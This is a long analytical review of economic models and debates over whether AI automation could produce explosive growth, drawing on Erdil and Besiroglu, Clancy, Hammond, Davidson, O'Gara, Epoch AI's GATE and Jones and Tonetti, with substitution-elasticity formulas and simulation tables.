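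If AI is unreliable, for example because it produces fake references, or if people don't trust it with important decisions, humans still have to check its work and make those decisions, so f is larger. For tasks where people simply prefer a human, Erdil and Besiroglu suggest an f of 5 to 10 percent and a σ of 0.7. With those values, output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu give five of the nine objections a 10 to 33 percent chance of blocking explosive growth and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the objections were independent and had chances of 20 and 5 percent respectively, the probability that all nine fail would be about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reject this calculation because several objections depend on the same unknown, σ, and would tend to succeed or fail together. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely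 as not", meaning 33 to 66 percent, if AI can do most or all tasks. Their shorter summary, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low, which rules out nearly all of Clancy's range.

### Clancy's case from steady automation

In his main argument, Clancy applies the model of Aghion and colleagues to invention and assumes that no task can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task takes half the time. But if machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year while every task also becomes 1 percent harder, the extra workers only offset the added difficulty, and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

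Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks make growth harder but not impossible. With three quarters of tasks automated, one might need ten times as many AI workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but AI workers are easy to multiply. This is true only up to a point, because the figure of ten fits a σ of about a third, and at that σ AI workers alone can at most double output, however many there are. The rest of the eightfold gain has to come from people moving to the tasks that aren't automated.

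Besiroglu claimed that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude while humans still did a quarter of tasks, which requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to be between 0.4 and 0.7. In Clancy's example σ is zero, and output rises only fourfold. This part of the disagreement is about the value of σ, which economists could in principle measure, although nobody has done so for tasks that AI has made almost free.

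The two sides also assumed different paths for automation. Clancy's steady growth requires machines to take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so the number automated annually keeps falling. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, so people run out of tasks after a century and growth speeds up sharply before then. Data on the pace of automation could show which assumption is closer to reality.

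Clancy pointed out that growth had not accelerated when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers. Nor had it accelerated as companies, which had every reason to automate their most expensive human work, spent more and more on research. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each did one small part of production and required costly changes to everything around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can needs fewer such changes, so firms could adopt it faster. Its developers can also improve it by buying more computing power, whereas earlier automation depended on engineers' ingenuity.

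Besiroglu expected developers to have enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of having enough to automate 20 percent. If the share of tasks done by humans fell from 80 to 10 percent over thirty years and σ were 0.5, output would rise 64-fold, or about 15 percent a year on average. That would be extraordinary growth, but not explosive by either definition unless much of it came near the end of that period. Besiroglu expected full automation to follow, and saw no reason for AI to stop just short of the last tasks.

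How much weight to give the past century depends mostly on one's priors. Clancy relies on a long period when automation and steady growth went together. Besiroglu relies on the longer history of accelerating growth that Davidson described, and on double-digit growth in East Asian countries as they caught up with richer ones. Neither has a historical example of a machine that could do nearly all human work.

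### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Clancy worried that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow automation in one industry after another, but did not think any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth.

Many of them involve physical work. Robots may be slow to arrive, and much of what workers know is not written down. An AI with a robot body might have to learn a trade at the speed of a human apprentice, because the work produces data only that fast. Besiroglu expected the rising price of physical work to draw investors into automating it. The review adds a better answer to the point about apprentices, which is that developers can copy an AI once it has learned, so one slow apprenticeship could produce a million plumbers. How well robots can learn such work is an empirical question.

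Experiments also take time, because researchers have to wait for diseases to progress, for social programmes to have an effect, and for rockets to be built and blow up. Besiroglu proposed launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, designing experiments better, and replacing some of them with simulations. This is persuasive for rockets, but less so for a drug trial that measures five-year survival, which takes five years however many patients join. Clancy rightly called these replies speculative, but engineers can test them one field at a time, so this too is a dispute about facts.

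Clancy expected democracies to be slow to update regulations such as planning permission, clinical trials, aviation approval and the licences that doctors, lawyers, plumbers and many others need. Besiroglu thought the prospect of multiplying output many times would create enormous pressure to remove such rules. The cost of training a given AI system was also falling by about 60 percent a year, so enforcing a ban on training would soon require unprecedented surveillance. Cheaper training would not remove other legal barriers, though, such as courts refusing to hear an AI lawyer.

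The review's historical example has a similar weakness. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated the bans between the 1780s and the 1840s. But England was trying to keep the new machines for itself, not to stop its own factories from using them. Clancy also objected that Besiroglu's argument assumes what it needs to prove, because the pressure for reform is overwhelming only if AI is as valuable as he says. Because there is so little evidence about rules that hold back a tenfold rise in output, their disagreement depends largely on their priors.

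In the debate, Besiroglu did not directly answer two of Clancy's other points. The first was that people pay for live concerts even though they can hear the best performances ever recorded, and that many prefer to learn in person. The review estimates that such preferences affect 5 to 10 percent of tasks, with a σ of 0.7. That would not stop explosive growth over twenty years, but a σ of a third for the same share of tasks would. Clancy's second point was that much of AI's effort would go into contests such as advertising, politics and patent disputes, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The formula does not account for this because it counts more of any task as more output.

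Each of Clancy's bottlenecks can be small, because the formula adds them all to the human share. With a σ of a third and a twenty-year transition, they need to total only 3 percent. But they must still exist at the end of the twenty years, and Clancy expected many of them to disappear eventually.

The underlying disagreement was about models. Clancy did not trust any economic model to make strong numerical forecasts outside the conditions it was built for. By the end, Besiroglu had widened the estimate to between 25 and 75 percent, which still did not overlap with Clancy's.

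### Hammond's criticism of the method

Samuel Hammond took a similar view of the models in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), calling Davidson's report and the review useful thought experiments but "limited methodologically". He objected that explosive growth follows trivially once a model lets machines replace all workers, and that the result is very sensitive to returns to scale. If doubling the machines gives slightly less than double the output, growth eventually fades. If it gives slightly more, output goes to infinity.

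That is a fair description of a model with fixed technology. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is less strict, since d can be well below 1 as long as r makes up the difference. Hammond has a stronger case for doubting that r would stay at 0.32. That figure is based on research done by humans, and nobody knows whether it would hold if AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold. Hammond expected r to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it did, and d were 1, growth could still be fast but would no longer accelerate.

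Hammond also questioned whether the work that stays human is essential. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned about $17.50 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. The baristas' wages are high because their customers are rich and choose to pay for human service. This helps explain why people might keep their jobs in an automated economy, but it does not make those jobs bottlenecks.

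Another argument was that production has to end in something people want, and even a millionaire with a garage full of cars has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them. Erdil and Besiroglu answer such objections by arguing that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if the economic value of human consumption did not. Hammond still expected a dramatic but temporary rise in growth, though not a sustained rate of 30 percent, which is fairly close to the burst of output described in the review.

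### What the authors came to think

In the later interview, Besiroglu found increasing returns the most persuasive argument and called the burst "kind of a worst-case argument". Automating remote work, about 30 percent of American jobs, would not be enough for many of the arguments, and with σ at 0.5 it would only about double output. Automating 80 or 90 percent of tasks could raise output by two or three orders of magnitude, which Besiroglu thought would be explosive if it took two or three decades. A hundredfold rise averages 26 percent a year over twenty years and 17 percent over thirty. A thousandfold rise averages 41 percent over twenty years and 26 percent over thirty, so only a thousandfold rise over twenty years averages more than 30 percent.

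Erdil's views changed more. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They estimated that research and development accounted for only about 20 percent of growth in American output per hour since 1988. About half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. The review's value of 0.32 for r assumes that research explains all improvement in productivity, which they called an "unsupported assumption". They still expected increasing returns, but thought much of the technological improvement would come from learning on the job and other sources outside formal research.

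Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argued that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

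Some people expect AI to get around the bottlenecks in the wider economy by first automating the research that improves AI software. Better software would produce better AI researchers, with no need for more chips. Erdil and Barnett doubted that this could go far, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. If σ between research effort and computing were 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the process would stop before software became ten times as efficient. They acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

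In the 2023 review, a σ of 0.7 allowed output to rise more than a thousandfold because people moved into the few tasks that AI can't do. The same σ limits progress much sooner in a software laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because adding researchers doesn't add chips. If computing accounts for half of research costs, infinite research effort would raise progress only fivefold.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the chance of a large software-only acceleration at about 10 percent over the next decade, defining it as AI algorithms improving ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubled. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett said Erdil had the most conservative timelines at the institute. Erdil still thought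 explosive growth was plausible, but only after AI had automated much of the economy, because chips, data and power stations would not multiply fast enough before then.

An engineer who builds AI systems questioned that limit in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. Much of the price of a complex machine such as an MRI scanner comes from skilled labour, including the labour used to make the specialised equipment that builds it. If AI made skilled labour free, such machines would become much cheaper and companies could build them much faster. This would help most with design and coordination. But some of the labour that goes into a scanner is manual, and AI that can only do remote work would not remove that cost.

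## Simulations in which automation stops short of all tasks

The burst of growth Erdil and Besiroglu describe is explosive only if automation spreads quickly, and they had to assume its pace. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had already built a simulation that calculates the pace from spending on AI and the results of that spending. AI eventually does every task in Davidson's version, but Aidan O'Gara, in *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, reran it with automation stopping partway. World growth still peaked at 44 percent a year when people kept a fifth of the tasks permanently.

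### How Davidson's simulation works

Davidson measures progress in AI by the effective compute of the largest training run so far. This is the amount of calculation that goes into the run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{calculations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² calculations with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and that 10³⁶ would produce AI that can do all of them. Cognitive tasks here include the thinking in manual jobs such as plumbing.

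AI takes over the tasks it can do, workers move to the rest, and output rises. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and software. Higher output pays for more computing power, better chips give more calculations per dollar, and better software gets more out of each calculation. The next training run is therefore larger, which lets AI do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Human investment also speeds up the loop. Davidson assumes investors "wake up" once AI can do 6 percent of tasks. After that, human work on AI software grows by 25 percent a year and human work on chips by 17 percent. He guessed these rates from past growth in research budgets, and the simulation includes no check on whether the spending would be profitable.

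*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, shows that the simulation uses the constant-elasticity formula three times, for goods and services, for chip research and for software research. Davidson's best guess for σ is two thirds. If unlimited AI does a share x of the tasks and the workers move to the rest, output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{3}$$

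That is a twofold rise if AI does 20 percent of the tasks, eightfold if it does half, and 64-fold if it does three quarters. In the simulation, some tasks can also be done only by machinery and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold until the economy built more equipment.

With the best-guess inputs, AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about five years. Without the help of AI in research and production, it would take about twelve. Davidson also ran the simulation 10,000 times with varied inputs. In the median results, the doubling time of world output is 21 years a decade before full automation, which is close to today's pace. It falls to 8.4 years five years before full automation and to 2.4 years two years before, or about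 33 percent growth a year. So growth becomes explosive while people still do some of the work. But in these runs AI is about to take over the remaining tasks, so they don't show what would happen if people kept some of them.

### Capping the share of tasks

O'Gara's reasons for capping automation were mostly legal and social. GPT-4 can pass the bar exam, but when the start-up DoNotPay planned to have it feed instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges. Expensive buildings still employ doormen even though automatic doors are common. O'Gara represented such obstacles by running Davidson's simulation unchanged until AI had taken over a chosen share of tasks, then stopping automation permanently.

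| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak annual growth of world output | Period of growth above 10 percent | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | none | none |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 | 5 years |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 | 10 years |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 | 14 years |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 | 34 years |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 | 47 years |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 | 63 years |
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 | no end |

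Peak growth reaches 30 percent when the cap on automation is between 60 and 80 percent of tasks. Linear interpolation between those two rows gives a threshold of about 67 percent, so growth could reach 30 percent even if people permanently kept about a third of the tasks. Besiroglu had told Clancy that a quarter might be enough to block explosive growth, but in these simulations growth would still peak at nearly 40 percent if people kept a quarter. Clancy's definition is harder to meet because it requires growth of 20 percent for a decade. With a 60 percent cap, growth peaks above 20 percent but exceeds 10 percent for only ten years.

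A higher cap on automation lengthens the burst of growth more than it raises the peak. Raising the cap from 80 to 95 percent of tasks makes peak growth about 60 percent higher, but keeps growth above 10 percent for more than three times as long.

### Why growth surges and then falls

While automation spreads, output rises because AI does more of each automated task and because workers concentrate on the fewer tasks left to humans. Once automation stops spreading, only the growth in AI's work continues, and it raises output by less and less.

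A simplified economy with no equipment shows how quickly this happens. Suppose σ is two thirds and AI does 80 percent of the tasks. The workers have all moved to the other 20 percent, so each human task has five times as many people as before. At first, AI also supplies five times the old amount of each automated task, so output is five times as high. The AI workforce then grows tenfold every three years.

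| Years since automation stopped | AI work on each automated task, compared with the people who did it before | Total output, compared with before automation | Average annual growth over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 5 times | |
| 3 | 50 times | 24 times | 70% |
| 6 | 500 times | 64 times | 38% |
| 9 | 5,000 times | 99 times | 16% |
| 12 | 50,000 times | 116 times | 5% |

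The AI workforce grows at a constant rate, but output can never exceed 125 times its original level, so output growth slows toward zero. In O'Gara's simulation, growth eventually falls to the rate of the slowest-growing task.

In the 80 percent case, growth is therefore explosive for part of the period from 2038 to 2052, as proponents expect, while the remaining human tasks set the growth rate in the second half of this century, as critics expect.

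### When the last tasks are only very difficult

A permanent cap on automation is an extreme assumption. In a second experiment, O'Gara let AI eventually do every task but assumed that some tasks would require far more computing power, as robotics might. The table gives the peak growth rate, then the number of years between the start of double-digit growth and full automation.

| Share of difficult tasks | 1,000 times more computing power | A million times more | A billion times more |
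|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59%, 6 years | 59%, 9 years | 60%, 15 years |
| 30% | 56%, 8 years | 35%, 12 years | 35%, 24 years |
| 50% | 75%, 9 years | 45%, 16 years | 37%, 41 years |

With no difficult tasks, growth in this version peaks at 109 percent, compared with 85 percent in the first experiment, probably because O'Gara changed the starting point. Davidson's simulation requires training runs several orders of magnitude larger than those of 2023 before AI can do even 1 percent of tasks, but O'Gara thought AI could already do more than that. In the new version, automation starts at zero and rises gradually.

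Growth exceeds 30 percent in all nine cases. If only a tenth of the tasks are difficult, the peak hardly depends on whether AI does them six years later, fifteen years later or never, because the burst of growth comes from automating the other nine tenths. Permanently capping automation at 90 percent of tasks also gave a peak of 60 percent. If half the tasks are difficult, the peak depends much more on whether AI ever does them. Growth peaks at 37 percent even when those tasks need a billion times more computing power, but it peaked at only 12 and 23 percent when automation was permanently capped at 40 and 60 percent of tasks.

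### What the burst depends on

Davidson's σ of two thirds is well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. O'Gara does not report runs with other values, but the formula for the ceiling shows how much room each one leaves for a burst:

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Largest rise in output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 60% | 3.7-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |
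| 80% | 10-fold | 25-fold | 125-fold |
| 95% | 72-fold | 400-fold | 8,000-fold |

With an 80 percent cap, double-digit growth lasted 14 years in the simulation. A 125-fold rise over that time would average 41 percent a year, but a tenfold rise would average only 18 percent. So with σ at 0.3, an 80 percent cap would probably still allow a decade of very fast growth, but explosive growth would need faster automation than Davidson's. Automation would more likely be slower, because the research tasks that AI can't yet do would also hold back progress in AI. Davidson ranks the strength of that research bottleneck among the seven inputs that most affect the speed of automation.

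All these figures depend on displaced workers taking up the remaining tasks. In a later discussion, Davidson said that the simulation "unrealistically assumes" that they do so immediately. If they stayed idle, the exponent in the formula would fall from 3 to 2, and output could rise at most 25-fold under an 80 percent cap.

A higher σ does not guarantee a bigger burst. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets σ at 1 in a calculator of what poor countries lose by adopting AI late. At that value there is no ceiling, so growth rises over a 15-year transition and then stays up. But it reaches only 7.7 percent a year if AI takes over half of today's human tasks, 12.1 percent if it takes over three quarters and 18 percent if it takes over all of them. The 18 percent comes from an earlier simulation by Korinek and Suh, and the other two figures are interpolated between it and today's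 2 percent. Human bottlenecks explain little of the large gap between these rates and O'Gara's, because even with no human tasks left, growth is 18 percent here and 85 percent in O'Gara's model.

The assumption of immediate deployment is harder to defend than the value of σ. Davidson's simulation puts AI to work as soon as it can do a task and there is enough computing power to run it, and Davidson says this strongly suggests that the simulated growth rates are too high. If every company took five years to adopt each kind of AI, the burst of growth would come about five years later, but if some took two years and others thirty, growth would be spread out and its peak would be lower. Over 40 years, the 125-fold rise averages only 13 percent a year.

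Physical construction also takes time. In a sector-by-sector model of the American economy, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could while holding consumption steady. Energy production would therefore grow by less than 41 percent a year at first. Output could still grow by 30 percent a year, but the higher peaks in O'Gara's table would be hard to reach so early unless output could grow much faster than energy use.

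The speed of automation in the simulation depends on how much more computing power it takes to automate all tasks than to automate 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from ten to 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin. One estimate uses data suggesting that a brain 10 percent larger adds about 5 IQ points, and extrapolates to a brain ten times as large. In the middle 80 percent of the 10,000 runs, AI took between 0.8 and 12.5 years to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them. At the slow end of that range, the burst of growth would last longer and peak lower.

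Some of the simulation's inputs can now be checked against events. In mid-2023, Davidson assumed the largest training run to date had used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest at the start of 2025 had used 5 × 10²⁵, about 17 times as many, not counting better algorithms. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about fivefold a year once investors woke up, and it actually grew roughly that fast. This suggests that investors woke up early, and that O'Gara's starting dates of 2035 to 2038 may be too late if the rest of the simulation is right.

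Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence for or against explosive growth, because the simulated economy grows at an ordinary rate until a few years before full automation. The simulated growth figures also depend on how much computation it takes to automate tasks. The assumption that 10³² calculations would automate a fifth of cognitive tasks is still a guess, and larger training runs do not confirm it.

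### GATE: investment as a choice

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps Davidson's loop between computing power, automation and output, but replaces the fixed investment rules with a single imaginary planner. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, other machines and research to maximise a typical household's satisfaction over time. By default, the planner knows that AI will automate everything, so it invests heavily in AI long before AI produces much.

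Adjustment costs restrain this investment. Under *GATE*'s default settings, ordinary machines cost one and a half times their normal price when they are added fast enough to double the stock in a year. Chips added at the same rate cost ten times their normal price, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on complicated supply chains. The economist Ben Golub, reviewing the paper, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but thought that writing them down gave people a useful starting point for argument.

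The default σ is about 0.6, slightly lower than Davidson's. About 10 percent of tasks are already automated at the start, which Epoch AI chose to match what the world spends on computing. The model leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which pushes its growth rates too low, and lets AI do physical work without robots, which pushes them too high.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default run may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then made three assumptions less favourable at once: displaced workers never find other tasks, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and AI developers have less incentive to do research because others share the benefits. Growth was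 still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

These results are growth rates at moments on the way to full automation, so they are not directly comparable with O'Gara's, although they look stronger. Even in the less favourable run, where investors fear that automation will stop at 30 percent, it continues past that point. In an economy where automation did stop there, growth would fall back as it does under O'Gara's caps, and a planner who knew this in advance would invest less from the start. Users of the model can set a permanent cap, and Epoch AI reports in its documentation that the results are generally similar if the cap is high enough. It does not specify how high, so O'Gara's table remains the more informative test of partial automation.

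GATE's predictions have also matched events poorly. Its default run predicts that the world would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI itself roughly estimates that major AI companies spent $200 billion in 2024. The same run predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive. Adding investors' doubts and the weaker incentive for research to the model reduces initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still many times the real amount.

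Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. It is at least as likely that the model overstates what early investment would achieve, since its planner is certain of success and doesn't need to buy robots. This especially weakens the finding of 20 percent growth at 30 percent automation, because that growth comes from an enormous AI workforce that someone would have to fund years in advance.

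## Jones and Tonetti's projection from seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on history, whereas Davidson's simulation and GATE derive it from guesses about how much computing power AI needs for each task. They estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the American economy since 1950, work out how much growth this produced, and project the process forward. Growth reaches only about 3 percent a year by 2080 if AI continues the historical pattern, but passes 30 percent before 2050 if machines everywhere start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

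The newest version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research dated 23 November 2026. The accounting figures that follow are those of the draft of 29 March, and most of the simulated growth rates come from slides that Jones presented on 1 May. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers were likely to change, and several soon did:

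| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | – |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | essentially all | 87% | – |
| Extra income by 2060 if AI continues the past | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

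### How the accounting works

From 1950 to 2023, output in the American private business sector grew faster than the machines and labour that went into it. The difference, called total factor productivity growth, averaged 1.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti attribute it to machines getting better at the tasks they do, people getting better at theirs, and other changes, such as higher quality, that help with every task.

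Automation is missing from this list because switching a task from a worker to a machine produces no immediate gain. A firm makes the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. If a weld costs a dollar by hand, the firm buys a robot once the robot can also do it for a dollar. The gain comes later, because the robot keeps improving faster than the welder would have. If it improves 3.6 percent a year faster, the weld costs about half as much after twenty years as it would by hand.

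Productivity growth is therefore

$$z + p + s_K\,(m - p)$$

where m and p are the yearly rates at which machines and people improve at their own tasks, z is the contribution of other changes, and s_K is capital's share of income. Every task gains at least z + p. The tasks that machines do gain a further m − p, and s_K, which averaged 35 percent, measures how much those tasks count.

Nobody records m or p, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from how automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Official statistics imply that the labour term in the constant-elasticity formula became 2.3 percent more productive each year. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, concentration contributes θ/(1 − σ) a year to this growth, where θ is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With θ at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, concentration contributes 2.4 percent a year, which leaves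 −0.1 percent for z + p. For total productivity to have grown by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The 2.4 percent contribution from concentration and the 3.6-point gap between machines and people are lower bounds, assuming that firms, on average, first automate the tasks that take the most human labour. Automating such a task frees more workers than automating a typical one. Jones and Tonetti justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, since long calculations take people many hours but are easy for machines. If firms had mostly automated tasks that take people little time, the gap could be narrower than 3.6 points.

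The same calculation gives a gap of at least 3.2 points in agriculture, 3.8 in software, 5.5 in motor vehicles, 8.5 in retail and 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

The finding that people have hardly improved since 1950 leaves out the large increase in their education, which the official statistics already count as additional labour. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

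The statistics imply that the capital term in the formula became 1 percent less productive each year, even though computers and machine tools plainly improved. Jones and Tonetti attribute this decline to automation, which spread firms' machines over more and more tasks.

### A count of tasks by ChatGPT

No statistical agency counts how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to go through the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They first asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

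By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share fell from 67 percent to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year. Machines do around half of the tasks in retail, the least automated sector, and over 85 percent in computers and electronics, the most automated.

Jones and Tonetti's method is rough. In their published instructions for the car industry, they still tell ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. In January, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March, they still planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

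### If automation had stopped in 1950

To measure how much automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower, so by 2023 productivity would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

The loss is so large because σ is below 1. The things that machines already made in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero (it was actually 42 percent in 2023). After that, better machines would have added almost nothing. In agriculture the loss would have been only 28 percent, partly because capital's share there is unusually high. For the other sectors, Jones and Tonetti stop automation in 1987. This removes about half of the growth in retail and software, but only a fifth in computer manufacturing.

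The loss from a real ban on automation would probably have been less than 87 percent. As Jones and Tonetti acknowledge, researchers would presumably have changed what they worked on, and some would have looked for ways to make people better at the remaining tasks.

How much growth automation "caused" also depends on how "caused" is defined. Switching a task to machines contributes nothing at the moment it happens, and the faster improvement in the years afterwards contributes most of the total. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, puts the contribution at around half.

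### How strong is the evidence for σ = 0.3?

Jones and Tonetti treat published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour as upper limits for σ between tasks. The lowest estimate they cite is 0.3, so σ between tasks may be lower than that. This estimate comes from a study by Gechert and colleagues of how research methods and publication bias affect such estimates. But the survey that Erdil and Besiroglu used gave higher estimates, so economists do not agree on the upper limit either.

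More recent versions seem to set σ at 0.2. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave that value when he discussed the paper in July 2026. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which output rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs. The formula for idle workers gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, but 35 percent if it is 0.3.

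The fall in computers' share of American business income, from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it gives little indication of how far below. If computing power had grown a thousandfold relative to total output since 2000 and computers still did exactly the same tasks, the fall would imply a σ of about 0.95. Under the same assumptions, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced the share to practically nothing. A σ of 0.3 fits the data only if computers also took over many new tasks. They did, but nobody knows how much this raised their share.

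A low σ also makes failures more damaging. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, gives figures from the paper for tasks worth 1 percent of output. If these tasks become ten times as productive, total output rises by less than 1 percent. If they become ten times less productive, total output immediately falls by 68 percent. These figures also fit a σ of 0.2.

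The loss is 68 percent if everyone stays in their old job. If all workers could move, as in the labour-only economy, some would go to the failing tasks and the loss would be only about 6 percent. The smaller figure is a better guide to a problem that lasts for years, and the larger one to a sudden breakdown, such as the failure of Delta's weight-and-balance software in November 2026, which Neely says delayed more than 1,000 flights.

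### How far the results move

Jones and Tonetti repeat the accounting with other values of σ, and with half the automation rate that ChatGPT reported. For private business, they get:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that people and other changes added per year | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Least by which machines improved faster than people | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
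| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

At a σ of 0.2, the same arithmetic gives a gap of about 2.9 points. A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen. So the claim that machines improve much faster than people holds for any σ in this range.

This result does not hold if the automation rate is halved. The gap then almost disappears, and nearly all past productivity growth could have come from people and other changes. Halving the rate means assuming that people still did 36 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 19 percent. An error that large would not be surprising from a language model asked to judge a hundred tasks over seventy years.

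### Two simulations of the future

The simulations add a feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research.

Ideas also get harder to find, so in the long run a 1 percent rise in research spending yields only a third of a percent more ideas. In the first simulation, 1 percent more ideas makes machines 4.1 percent better, which matches the history of private business. In the second, it makes them 10 percent better, which matches the computer industry. In both simulations, 1 percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent better. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent figure by introspection, to fit how little people seem to have improved in the past.

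They run each simulation three times. In one run, people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks. In another, machines eventually do everything. In the baseline run, the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. The growth rates in Jones's May slides are:

| Simulation | Year | Annual growth | Income per person, compared with steady 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
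| | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| All machines improve like computers | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| | 2050 | – | 23.5 times |

In the first simulation, the three runs are indistinguishable for about 75 years and then diverge. With full automation, growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If the human share shrinks towards zero, growth climbs towards 19 percent a year.

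The three paths look alike for so long because the last few tasks hardly affect growth until automation reaches them. If the human share keeps falling by 1.7 percent a year, it will take about 110 years to get from 19 percent to 3 percent. The flywheel shortens this somewhat, but a worker in 2060 still could not tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

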